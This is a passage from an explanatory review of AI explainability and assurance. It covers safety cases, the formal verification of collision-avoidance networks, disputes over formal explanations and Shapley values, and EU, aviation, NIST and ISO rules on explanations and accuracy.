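The lack of explanations matters less for SMIRK than it would for the ventilator model. Engineers with a simulator can create nearly any test they want, and the SMIRK team generated 4,928 pedestrian scenarios for its data alone. Doctors cannot take patients off ventilators early to test a model, so they have to rely more on past records. Those records may contain misleading patterns, so doctors have more to gain from seeing what a model has learned.

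### Guidance from the ICO and a proposal for the NHS

In 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI, published the guidance *Explaining decisions made with AI*. An annexe describes assurance cases that lead from goals to claims, arguments and evidence. The goals include fairness as well as safety. For example, an organisation might support a fairness goal by claiming that the outcome its model predicts does not reflect past discrimination, and offer records of how its staff chose that outcome as evidence.

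The ICO and the Turing Institute use the word "explanation" more broadly than most researchers do. For them, it includes an account of how an organisation designed and checked its system, so an assurance case can be part of an explanation. York's researchers instead treat an explanation of the model as one piece of evidence in an assurance case.

Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposed adding explanations to the safety documents that England's National Health Service (NHS) already requires. Two NHS standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products, require a log of hazards and a clinical safety case. Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, notes that neither standard says how to document what an AI model has learned. The proposal has five checkpoints:

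1. While identifying hazards, use global explanations to look for bias and unexpected dependencies.
2. During validation, check with local explanations that individual predictions agree with clinical reasoning.
3. During clinical evaluation, find out whether clinicians can understand and use the explanations.
4. Before release, summarise the findings in the safety case and link them to the remaining risks.
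5. After release, watch for changes in the explanations over time.

The fifth could be the most useful, because a hospital can compute explanations as soon as a model makes its predictions, without waiting for outcomes. If a model begins to rely on different inputs, something may have gone wrong, or the hospital's patients may have changed and the model may be handling them well. Staff would have to investigate to find out which.

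Gigiu illustrates the proposal with a simulated model that warns of sepsis. SHAP values showed that the model relied heavily on age and white blood cell count, and too little on breathing rate and lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood during sepsis. The model might therefore miss patients with unusual symptoms, a risk that was recorded in the hazard log. After retraining, the SHAP values were better balanced.

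Using an explanation to record the hazard is sensible, because people then know what to test next. But better-balanced SHAP values don't show that the hazard has gone. Showing that would require counts of the unusual cases the model missed before and after retraining, which the example does not include.

Gigiu is not entirely consistent about how much weight explanations should carry, calling them both "corroborative rather than conclusive" and "core safety evidence". The proposal does say that they should not replace tests of performance and bias, and it recommends reporting how stable they are, because SHAP and LIME can give different results on different runs. Gigiu also extends the scheme to language models, whose explanations raise problems of their own.

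### Has anyone tested whether this catches more faults?

None of these publications reports an experiment on whether reviewers find more faults when a safety case includes explanations. Ward and Habli left trying their template with practitioners to future work. Hawkins and colleagues planned to validate AMLAS with case studies after publishing the first version. SMIRK is one such case study, and it shows that a separate team can follow the process from beginning to end. But no second team built the same system without AMLAS, so nobody can say how many faults the process prevented. Gigiu's proposal had not been tried in a working NHS setting.

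Counting publications also overstates the independent support for these approaches, because Ibrahim Habli of York co-wrote the interpretability template, AMLAS and the ventilator study.

It would be fairly easy to design an experiment to test whether explanations help reviewers. Researchers could plant faults in several models, write each model's safety case with and without explanations, and give the two versions to separate groups of experienced reviewers. They would then count the faults each group found and the sound models it wrongly rejected. The study in which 200 people judged a dog-breed classifier came close to this, but participants saw explanations without other evidence, and most were not doing a safety reviewer's job. Reviewers of a safety case would also have test results, which might help them decide where to look.

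## Formal explanations and machine-checked proofs, 2017 to today

The SMIRK team's 50 simulated drives could not rule out a failure rate of up to 6%. A mathematical proof can instead cover every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody would think to test. AMLAS accepts proofs as well as tests, but early verification tools could handle only very small neural networks, such as one with 10 to 20 hidden units (the units between the inputs and the outputs). In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of networks with 300 hidden units.

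### Verifying a collision-avoidance system

ACAS Xu helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. It uses the positions and speeds of its own aircraft and a nearby one to give one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can stay on course, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that the table was too large for certified aircraft hardware. They later developed 45 neural networks that could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes.

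Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distances and angles vary continuously, so no number of tests can cover every case, and a network might give bad advice in an untested one.

Each network has five inputs, 300 hidden units and five outputs, which are scores for the five advisories. The network selects the advisory with the lowest score. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum *x* of values from the previous layer and outputs max(0, *x*). The unit is on when it outputs *x* unchanged and off when it outputs zero. For any fixed combination of on and off units, the network becomes a set of linear equations, and a verifier can use a standard algorithm called simplex to check whether they have a solution within given limits. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

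The verifier proves a property by searching for an input that violates it and showing that none exists. For example, a tiny network with two hidden units might calculate max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*), and we want to prove that its output never exceeds 1 when *x* is between 0 and 1. Since *x* is never negative, the second unit contributes zero and the output is *x*. A violation would need an *x* that is both at most 1 and greater than 1, so the property holds. The verifier doesn't have to try all four combinations of on and off, because the limits on *x* determine what each unit does.

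Reluplex uses this on a larger scale. It lets some units break the max(0, *x*) rule while it looks for a solution, then repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into two cases, on and off, only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units was enough to settle all the others.

They checked ten properties, including these six:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
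|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
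| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
| If the aircraft are far apart vertically, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| If the aircraft are far apart vertically and the last advisory was a weak left turn, the next is the same or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

The other four properties held wherever they checked them. The proofs for the first row took more than four days of computing.

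Reluplex could find violations of the two properties, but people had to decide what was wrong in each case. The network that violated the last property did not match the lookup table, a fault that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain it. The 35 networks that gave "clear of conflict" the worst score were behaving acceptably, and the specification was at fault, as it was for the high-pitched smoke alarm. These networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may get advice to keep turning even when the other aircraft is far away.

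A proof also covers only the situations in the specification. For example, the property about an aircraft straight ahead applies to distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, so its proof does not cover an aircraft 1,400 feet away. The ten properties do not include a guarantee that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues hoped to prove that by combining their method with another.

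Checking for adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to change the output, requires less knowledge of aviation. Katz and colleagues ran this check around five arbitrary points for one of the networks. At one point, they found a change of at most 0.05 in each input that altered the advisory, and proved that no change of 0.025 or less would do so. Proofs took much longer for larger ranges, rising at another point from six seconds for changes up to 0.01 to about four hours for changes up to 0.1. Such a proof shows only that the advice stays the same near one point, so a network that gave the same bad advice throughout the range would also pass.

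Reluplex rounds numbers as it calculates. Katz and colleagues could limit the rounding errors but could not guarantee that those errors never led to a false proof.

### Explanations that come with a proof

A verifier can also explain a single output. It looks for a set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. Researchers call the set a formal explanation, or an abductive explanation, if it is also minimal, meaning that no value can be left out. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, write the main condition for a model κ, an input *v* and a set of features *X* roughly like this:

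for every possible input *x*: if *xᵢ* = *vᵢ* for all *i* in *X*, then κ(*x*) = κ(*v*)

The verifier finds such a set by fixing every input at its actual value, then freeing the inputs one at a time. Each time, it searches for values of the freed inputs that would change the output. If there are none, the newly freed input stays free. Otherwise, the verifier fixes it again.

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) demonstrates this with a small model that sorts animals into seven classes and correctly labels a bear as a mammal. The verifier first lets "no feathers" vary. The label stays the same, because an animal that gives milk scores 0.36 as a mammal and no other class can score above 0.29. If "gives milk" can also vary, the model would label an animal with feathers and no milk as a bird, so "gives milk" has to stay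 fixed. Every other feature can vary, which leaves "gives milk" as the whole explanation. The model would classify any animal that gives milk as a mammal, whatever its other features.

### A proved explanation of a wrong answer

Here is an invented model that recommends an antibiotic. It has three yes-or-no inputs, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- *x*₁: the patient has a bacterial infection.
- *x*₂: the patient has a fever.
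- *x*₃: the patient is not allergic to the drug.

The model recommends the drug if *x*₁ and (*x*₂ or *x*₃). For a patient with the values (1, 1, 1), it outputs 1. The verifier explains this in three steps:

| Input freed | Can the output change? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | Yes, if *x*₁ is 0 | Fix it again |
| *x*₂ | No, because *x*₁ and *x*₃ are both 1 | Leave it free |
| *x*₃ | Yes, if *x*₂ and *x*₃ are both 0 | Fix it again |

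The explanation is {*x*₁, *x*₃}. If the verifier had freed *x*₃ before *x*₂, it would have found {*x*₁, *x*₂} instead. These are the only two correct explanations.

We can also ask what would have to change for the model not to recommend the drug. Changing *x*₁ is enough, and so is changing *x*₂ and *x*₃ together. Both {*x*₁} and {*x*₂, *x*₃} are minimal because neither includes an unnecessary change, even though the second is larger.

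Each explanation shares at least one input with every minimal change, because otherwise someone could make the change without touching the inputs that are supposed to fix the output. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) shows that the explanations are exactly the minimal sets that overlap every minimal change, and vice versa. A verifier that has found every minimal change can therefore work out every explanation. A verifier could also show whether five was the smallest number of changed inputs that would reverse the prediction in the ventilator study.

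Now suppose the correct rule is to give the drug if *x*₁ and *x*₃ are both true, meaning that the infection is bacterial and the patient is not allergic. The model matches this rule for seven of the eight possible patients. The exception is (1, 1, 0), a patient with a bacterial infection, a fever and an allergy. The model recommends the drug for this patient, which could be dangerous.

The only formal explanation of this wrong answer is {*x*₁, *x*₂}. The proof is valid because the model recommends the drug whenever there is a bacterial infection and a fever, whatever the value of *x*₃. The same set explains the correct answer for (1, 1, 1). The proof guarantees that the explanation is faithful to the model, but it is no evidence that the answer is right.

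The explanation can still help a doctor find the fault. She knows that allergies matter, and the explanation proves that the model will recommend the drug to every patient with a bacterial infection and a fever, allergic or not. A LIME explanation that gave allergy a low score would not prove this.

But this depends on which patient and which explanation she sees. For the patient without an allergy, the verifier might return {*x*₁, *x*₃}, "bacterial infection and no allergy". This is the correct rule, so it would probably reassure the doctor even though the model is faulty.

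If someone wrote down the specification "never recommend the drug to an allergic patient", the verifier would find the patient (1, 1, 0) without needing an explanation or a person to notice the problem.

### How often LIME and Anchor fail a formal check

Ignatiev and colleagues also used a verifier to check explanations from other methods, LIME and Anchor. Anchor, which came later, gives each explanation as an if-then rule.

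Anchor explained the classification of a pit viper with the rule that an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad in the same data also meets these conditions, but the model classified it as an amphibian. The verifier's explanation had six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

The main experiment used models made of many small decision trees, trained on five sets of data about people. The table shows how often the features in an explanation did not fix the model's answer:

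| Data | People | LIME | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of US adults | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% |
| Loans from a lending website | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Reoffending after prison in North Carolina | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| Defendants scored by the COMPAS system | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| German loan applicants | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% |

The test behind these poor figures is very strict. A single exception among all possible inputs counts as a failure, even if it describes a person who could not exist. LIME and Anchor are meant to describe how a model behaves near one case, and a rule can be useful if it nearly always holds there. LIME also produces scores, not rules, so the researchers had to treat its features as if they were meant to determine the model's answer, which LIME does not guarantee.

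The results show that these explanations are not guarantees. A claim in a safety case that two facts about an applicant always determine a model's decision needs a formal check. Engineers could test the weaker claim that they usually do by measuring how often the rule holds for real applicants.

The guarantee also makes explanations longer. For the German applicants, Anchor used an average of 2.2 of the 21 features, while the verifier's minimal explanations used nine. An applicant might well find a shorter explanation easier to understand, even though it is less reliable.

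### The dispute over Shapley values

Marques-Silva and Huang argued that SHAP can mislead people about which features matter even when its Shapley values are calculated exactly.

Marques-Silva and Huang give the example of a model with four yes-or-no inputs. It outputs 1 only if input 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four inputs are 0, the output is 0. Inputs 2, 3 and 4 being 0 is enough to guarantee this output, and changing any one of them would flip it. Input 1 is in no formal explanation and in no minimal change that flips the output, so they call it irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value is 0.17, the largest of the four, while each of the others has −0.12.

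This happens because SHAP averages the output over the possible values of the other inputs. Across all 16 combinations of inputs, the average output is 3/16. Fixing input 1 at 0 doubles this to 3/8, since the model outputs 1 only when input 1 is 0. So input 1 gets a high score for making an output of 1 more likely, even though the actual output was 0.

To measure how common such problems are, the researchers checked all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four inputs. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant input scored higher than a relevant one for at least one combination of inputs. The rate for individual explanations was lower. Across all 16 input combinations of every function, the problem occurred in about 10% of cases, and an irrelevant input had the largest score in only 0.16%. Real models are not a random selection of such functions, so their rates could be higher or lower.

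One objection is that Shapley values and formal explanations measure different things, so they need not agree. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, replied that an irrelevant input should have no importance, because nobody needs to change it to get a different answer. This argument is strong for a refused loan applicant who wants to know what would reverse the decision, but weaker for a data scientist who wants to know how much learning an input's value shifts the expected output. Shapley values address the data scientist's question, and they answer it correctly in the four-input example.

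Shapley values also come in several versions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes between setting a feature to a value and observing that it has that value. The two can give very different scores when features are correlated, as age and years of employment are. But choosing between them would not solve the problem here, because the two give the same scores when features are independent, as they are in the four-input example.

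By 2025 the critics had narrowed their claim. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem to the total that SHAP shares out, rather than to Shapley's method of sharing it, and proposes a corrected version. For example, one could give a group of features one point if it fixes the output and none otherwise, then divide the point by Shapley's method. In the four-input example, inputs 2, 3 and 4 would each get a third of a point and input 1 would get nothing. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which is mainly about databases, also suggests measures based on Shapley values that might avoid the problem.

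The narrower claim is easier to accept, but it is still bad news for people who use the existing software. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) extends the criticism to models that predict a number instead of a category. Marques-Silva and Huang also reported finding little or no correlation in their experiments between exact Shapley values and the SHAP software's estimates.

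### Larger networks

Formal explanations are slow to compute because a verifier has to run a new check for every input it frees. If each check took four hours, like the slowest of Reluplex's checks for small changes, explaining one 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit would take more than four months. Verifying networks of this kind is also NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most researchers think none exists.

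Explaining a smaller network first can save time. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes how to shrink a network so that any set of inputs that determines the smaller network's output also determines the original's. This set serves as the explanation, but it may contain more inputs than necessary, so the method gradually restores the network's detail and removes inputs until the explanation is minimal for the original network.

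*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calculates limits on how far the output could move when many inputs vary, then discards inputs that cannot change the answer, so it doesn't need to free inputs in a particular order. Because the limits are approximate, it may keep some inputs that it could have freed, and the researchers devised a way to measure how far the result could be from a minimal explanation. They tested FAME on what they call medium- to large-scale networks, where it found smaller explanations in less time than VERIX+, an earlier method. They describe it as the first method to scale to large networks while also making explanations smaller. Two of the five researchers work at Airbus, which has an interest in certifying networks for aircraft.

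Verification itself has also moved on to other designs. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the 2017 approach to convolutional networks.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Reluplex does not need anyone to understand the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether understanding a network makes proofs about it shorter. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what each of a network's internal parts computes.

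They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time. The researchers could measure this exactly because there are only 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Running a network on all of them proves its accuracy, but the proof is very long.

The researchers found that the networks used a simple method. A transformer gives each item in its input a certain amount of attention, which determines how much the item counts toward the answer. In these networks, attention grew by a factor of about 3.4 each time a number increased by one. With the numbers 5, 29, 30 and 31, for example, about 73% of the attention would go to 31. The network then copied the numbers it attended to into its output, so its answer was usually the largest number.

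Gross and colleagues used this knowledge to write shorter proofs. For example, they proved that a network of this type must get the sequence 5, 9, 20, 12 right if it is right on every sequence that ends in 12, has 20 as its largest number and contains at most one other number, either 5 or 9. A computer then needs to check only sequences with up to three different numbers, of which there are far fewer. Other proofs were shorter still because they used the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size.

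| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | At least 99.9% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | At least 95.3% |
| Also use the way attention grows with size | 2 million | At least 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique for combining estimates | 2 million | At least 34.9% |

The networks are the same in every row. The proved accuracy falls because a proof has to cover the worst case for anything it leaves out. Suppose ten poorly understood parts of a network can each shift a score by 1 in either direction. If the directions are random, the total shift is typically about 3, but a proof has to allow for 10. Gross and colleagues found that such errors build up quickly from one part of a network to the next, and consider this a major obstacle to using the approach on larger models.

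The study suggests a good way to test an explanation of how a network works. The researchers proved that their calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network of this type, so a mistaken explanation could only lower the proved accuracy, not lead to a false guarantee. As expected, proofs that relied on a simplified account of attention gave better results for networks that the account fitted more closely, even when the proofs were equally long. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats this kind of proof as a way to judge the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation.

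This is still far from a practical method for assurance. The networks had one layer and left out parts that ordinary transformers have. The task, finding the largest of four numbers, was also easy to specify. No formula defines which X-rays show pneumonia, so nobody could state the theorem to prove.

### Correctness without understanding

Mathematics does not have this difficulty, because a theorem is an exact statement. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down after a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 025* of the newsletter The Hallway Track that 10,000 AI agents working at once produced the proof in 88 hours, and that OpenAI had it verified in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

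Lean checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms. A mathematician can therefore know that the theorem is true without following the argument or knowing how the agents found it. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. This theorem, for example, concerns fluids with an outside force, so it doesn't by itself show what happens without one. Olga Holtz, a mathematician quoted by Torres, pointed out that Lean also cannot determine who deserves the credit.

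Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major open problems, but objected that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Mathematicians used to gain new ideas by solving a famous problem, and then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists feared that producing true-or-false answers ever faster would damage this process.

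Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thought the medallists' objections would become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he noted that people have long accepted arguments too large for one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up thousands of pages written over decades. He expected groups of mathematicians to interpret AI's proofs together, as they already do with difficult human ones.

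The two sides disagree about what happens to understanding when correctness no longer requires it, and neither side's argument depends on the proof being wrong. Losing that understanding is serious for a mathematician, because understanding is the purpose of the work. It matters less to the operator of an unmanned aircraft, who needs the proof to be sound and the property to be the right one. Reluplex split its problem into cases more than 1.5 million times to prove the first property in the ACAS Xu table, and no engineer would learn much from reading all those cases.

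## What laws and standards require, 2023 to today

A proof needs an exact specification, and laws rarely provide one. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires certain systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. It also requires that users can interpret these systems' outputs, and it gives some of the people affected a right to an explanation. These duties protect different people, and a company can meet one without meeting the others.

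### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and applies most of its requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples of these systems, including software that sorts job applications, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. One reason it gives for the law is that people cannot always find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether, for example, an applicant was rejected unfairly.

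The company that puts a system on the market is its provider, and the organisation that uses it is the deployer. If a bank buys a credit-scoring model from a software company, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The loan applicant is neither, and most of the information goes to the deployer.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. In the hypothetical X-ray example, a provider who knew that the model relied on a marker would have to warn hospitals that their labelling practices affect its accuracy, but a provider who had never checked for such shortcuts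 might have nothing to disclose.

The wording on explanations is weaker, because the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output only "where applicable". Providers therefore don't have to choose an interpretable model or attach SHAP scores to every prediction, as long as deployers can interpret the output another way.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Explanations added to help with interpretation could make this bias worse. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice even when it was wrong. Article 14 does not require providers to test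 for this effect.

Article 15, in the same European Commission edition, requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Providers must declare the system's accuracy and how they measured it, and where appropriate they must protect the system against adversarial examples. The Act leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

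A declared figure lets buyers compare products, but an average can hide a dangerous fault. The SMIRK braking system missed one simulated man in 3.8% of images and one simulated woman in 0.1%. A buyer who saw only the average of about 2% would not know about the problem with the man. Article 13 requires figures for particular groups only "when appropriate", so whether buyers learn of such a fault can depend on who decides what is appropriate.

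### The postponement of July 2026

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that, the EU adopted an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

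The main reason was that both the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies for separate standards on transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but following an official one can give them a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities presume they meet the corresponding duty. The standards will therefore do much to determine what "appropriate" means in practice.

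Few of the standards are ready. Luxembourg's list of standards, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), shows that by July 2026 the European committee had published a standard for quality management. The standards on transparency, human oversight and the accuracy of computer vision were still drafts. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists an English version of the draft on human oversight, dated September 2026.

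Many existing systems will also be exempt from the rules for longer. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements until it changes the design significantly. A bank could therefore buy a credit model in November 2027 and use it for years without the information that Article 13 requires. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

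### Is acceptable risk the same as trustworthiness?

The EU AI Act aims to promote trustworthy AI, but its test for high-risk systems is whether the remaining risks are acceptable. People may still trust bad systems or distrust good ones. In a 2023 article, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that the EU had conflated trustworthiness with acceptable risk. They reviewed research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, and concluded that the Act rests on a simplistic idea of trust and that the EU was overselling what the Act could achieve.

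A product can meet an official standard and still fail, as with the smoke alarms that met theirs but often didn't wake children. The organization that accepts a risk may also not be the one that bears it. A lender may think it acceptable to refuse one in 20 of the applicants who would have repaid, but the people it refuses have not agreed to that.

The case for a risk-based law is that checking is expensive and should go where mistakes do the most harm. The Commission says that most AI systems pose little or no risk. Demanding a safety case for a spam filter, for example, would be wasteful. No useful system is free of risk, so engineers need a threshold for acceptable risk, as they do in an assurance case.

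The criticism of the word "trustworthy" and of who sets the threshold for acceptable risk is convincing, but it does not justify treating all AI systems alike. The EU could keep its risk categories and give the people affected more say in setting that threshold.

A risk-based law also depends on sorting systems correctly. For AI in regulated products, the July amendment narrowed what counts as a safety component. Software has no safety function if the provider states that it is meant only for convenience or better performance. However, a component still counts if its failure would endanger people, whatever the provider intended.

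### A refused phone contract

While the AI Act's duties are on hold, people in the EU can already use the GDPR, the data protection law whose wording scholars argued over in 2017. The main ruling concerns an Austrian woman, called CK in the judgment. A phone company refused her a €10-a-month mobile contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough.

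She asked how the agency had reached this result. It gave her a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. Yet this information indicated that her credit standing was very good. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had not told her enough, but Vienna's city council refused to enforce the ruling, even though the agency had provided nothing more.

CK went to court again, and the judges in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have received the same value. So that she could check this information, the agency would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The judges then asked the EU's highest court whether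 the GDPR required all this.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the automated decision-making mechanism and its result. The ruling went against the view of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi that the law's binding articles required only a general description of the system. A company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, briefly and in plain language, and cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse.

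The judges thought that neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet this standard, because most people could not follow them. They suggested that it could be enough to tell someone the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result. Researchers had proposed this kind of counterfactual explanation in 2017.

The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. "We gave your data equal weight" is short and easy to understand, but it does not meet the requirement if the agency used another method to produce the result the phone company received. The Court held that if there were two different results, the agency had to explain the difference.

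CK got less than the expert had recommended. The Vienna judges had asked whether she must receive enough information to check the explanation herself, and the Court's answer does not include such a right. Another part of the same article lets her check whether her personal data are correct. If a company says that other information is a trade secret or includes other people's data, it must give the material to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much to pass on. A judge with an expert's help may therefore be able to test whether an explanation is faithful even when the person who received it cannot. The Court also ruled out an Austrian law that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

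Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in an earlier case, in 2023, the Court treated a credit score itself as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. This closed a possible loophole in which the credit agency could say it had only calculated the score, while the phone company could say it did not know how the score worked.

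This remedy can also be slow. In this case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled more than five years after CK's first victory, and according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the national court still has to decide the dispute.

### The AI Act's own right to an explanation

Article 86, in the European Commission's edition, also gives people the right to ask for an explanation of some decisions. The right applies when a deployer uses a high-risk system from Annex III to make a decision that significantly affects someone, and that person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. If asked, the deployer must clearly explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

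In a December 2025 presentation, included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission told national officials that this right might in theory apply before the other rules did, but would have no practical effect until the rules for classifying systems as high-risk applied. Under the dates adopted since then, people will not be able to use the right until December 2027.

Article 86 goes further than the GDPR in one respect, because it does not require the decision to be fully automated. It could therefore help an applicant whose loan officer looked at a score before refusing her. But it applies only where no other EU law provides the right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, published an argument that Article 86's practical impact may be limited because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. The article also leaves out many patients, because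 it covers only systems listed in Annex III, which does not include software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

The wording of Article 86 may allow thin explanations. Suppose a bank writes: "Our credit model gave you 41 points out of 100. Our loan officer refused your application because we require 50." This covers the model's role and the main element of the decision, but the applicant still doesn't know why she got 41. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which the bank's letter would not do. The courts have not yet had the chance to interpret Article 86, but if they interpret it as they did the GDPR, the letter will probably fail in law as well.

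Neither right entitles the applicant to know how often the system is wrong. The bank receives the model's accuracy figures under Article 13, but Article 86 does not require it to pass them on.

### Learning assurance and explainability in aviation

Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft, but the EU must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules. The July amendment extended this duty to more parts of aviation law.

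The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning since 2021. Learning assurance, one of two kinds of work the guidance distinguishes, is a planned process for showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and training, and that the model performs well enough, including on inputs it has not seen. To address the traceability problem described earlier, engineers set requirements for the data, the training and the finished model, and check each of them.

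Explainability means giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results. EASA distinguishes between two audiences for this information. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need enough detail to examine the system during development or after an incident. Pilots and other users need an explanation they can use while they work, with suitable detail and at the right time.

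EASA accepts in its guidance that engineers may not always be able to understand an AI system's inner workings well enough. They may then have to limit the remaining risk in another way, for example with a monitor or a conventional backup system. SMIRK's anomaly detector was such a safeguard.

In November 2025, EASA's NPA 2025-07 proposed turning this approach into detailed specifications. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them in a team, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

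This division of labour fits the evidence on explanations better than a single requirement for "trustworthy" AI would. An explanation cannot replace learning assurance, so a developer cannot use a convincing one to make up for gaps in a model's test data.

### NIST and ISO

NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST describes one of them, being "valid and reliable", as a necessary condition for trustworthiness and draws it as the base that supports the others, which include being explainable and interpretable.

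Under NIST's framework, an AI system that gives excellent explanations of unreliable answers is not trustworthy. This improves on the 2021 survey's definition of assurance, which listed validity and explainability side by side. NIST also recommends evaluating the two separately, and warns that organisations may have to trade some accuracy for interpretability or the other way round.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC TS 6254 in 2025. It describes what developers, users, policymakers and others may want from explanations, and which methods could help at each stage of a system's life. A method that helps an engineer find a shortcut the model has learned may not help a loan applicant. Because the guidance is about explanations, following it is not evidence that a model is accurate. ISO and the IEC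 have published a separate series on the robustness of neural networks and, as of July 2026, had drafts on measuring performance and on the safety of systems that use AI.

### The UK's assurance market and Canada's banks

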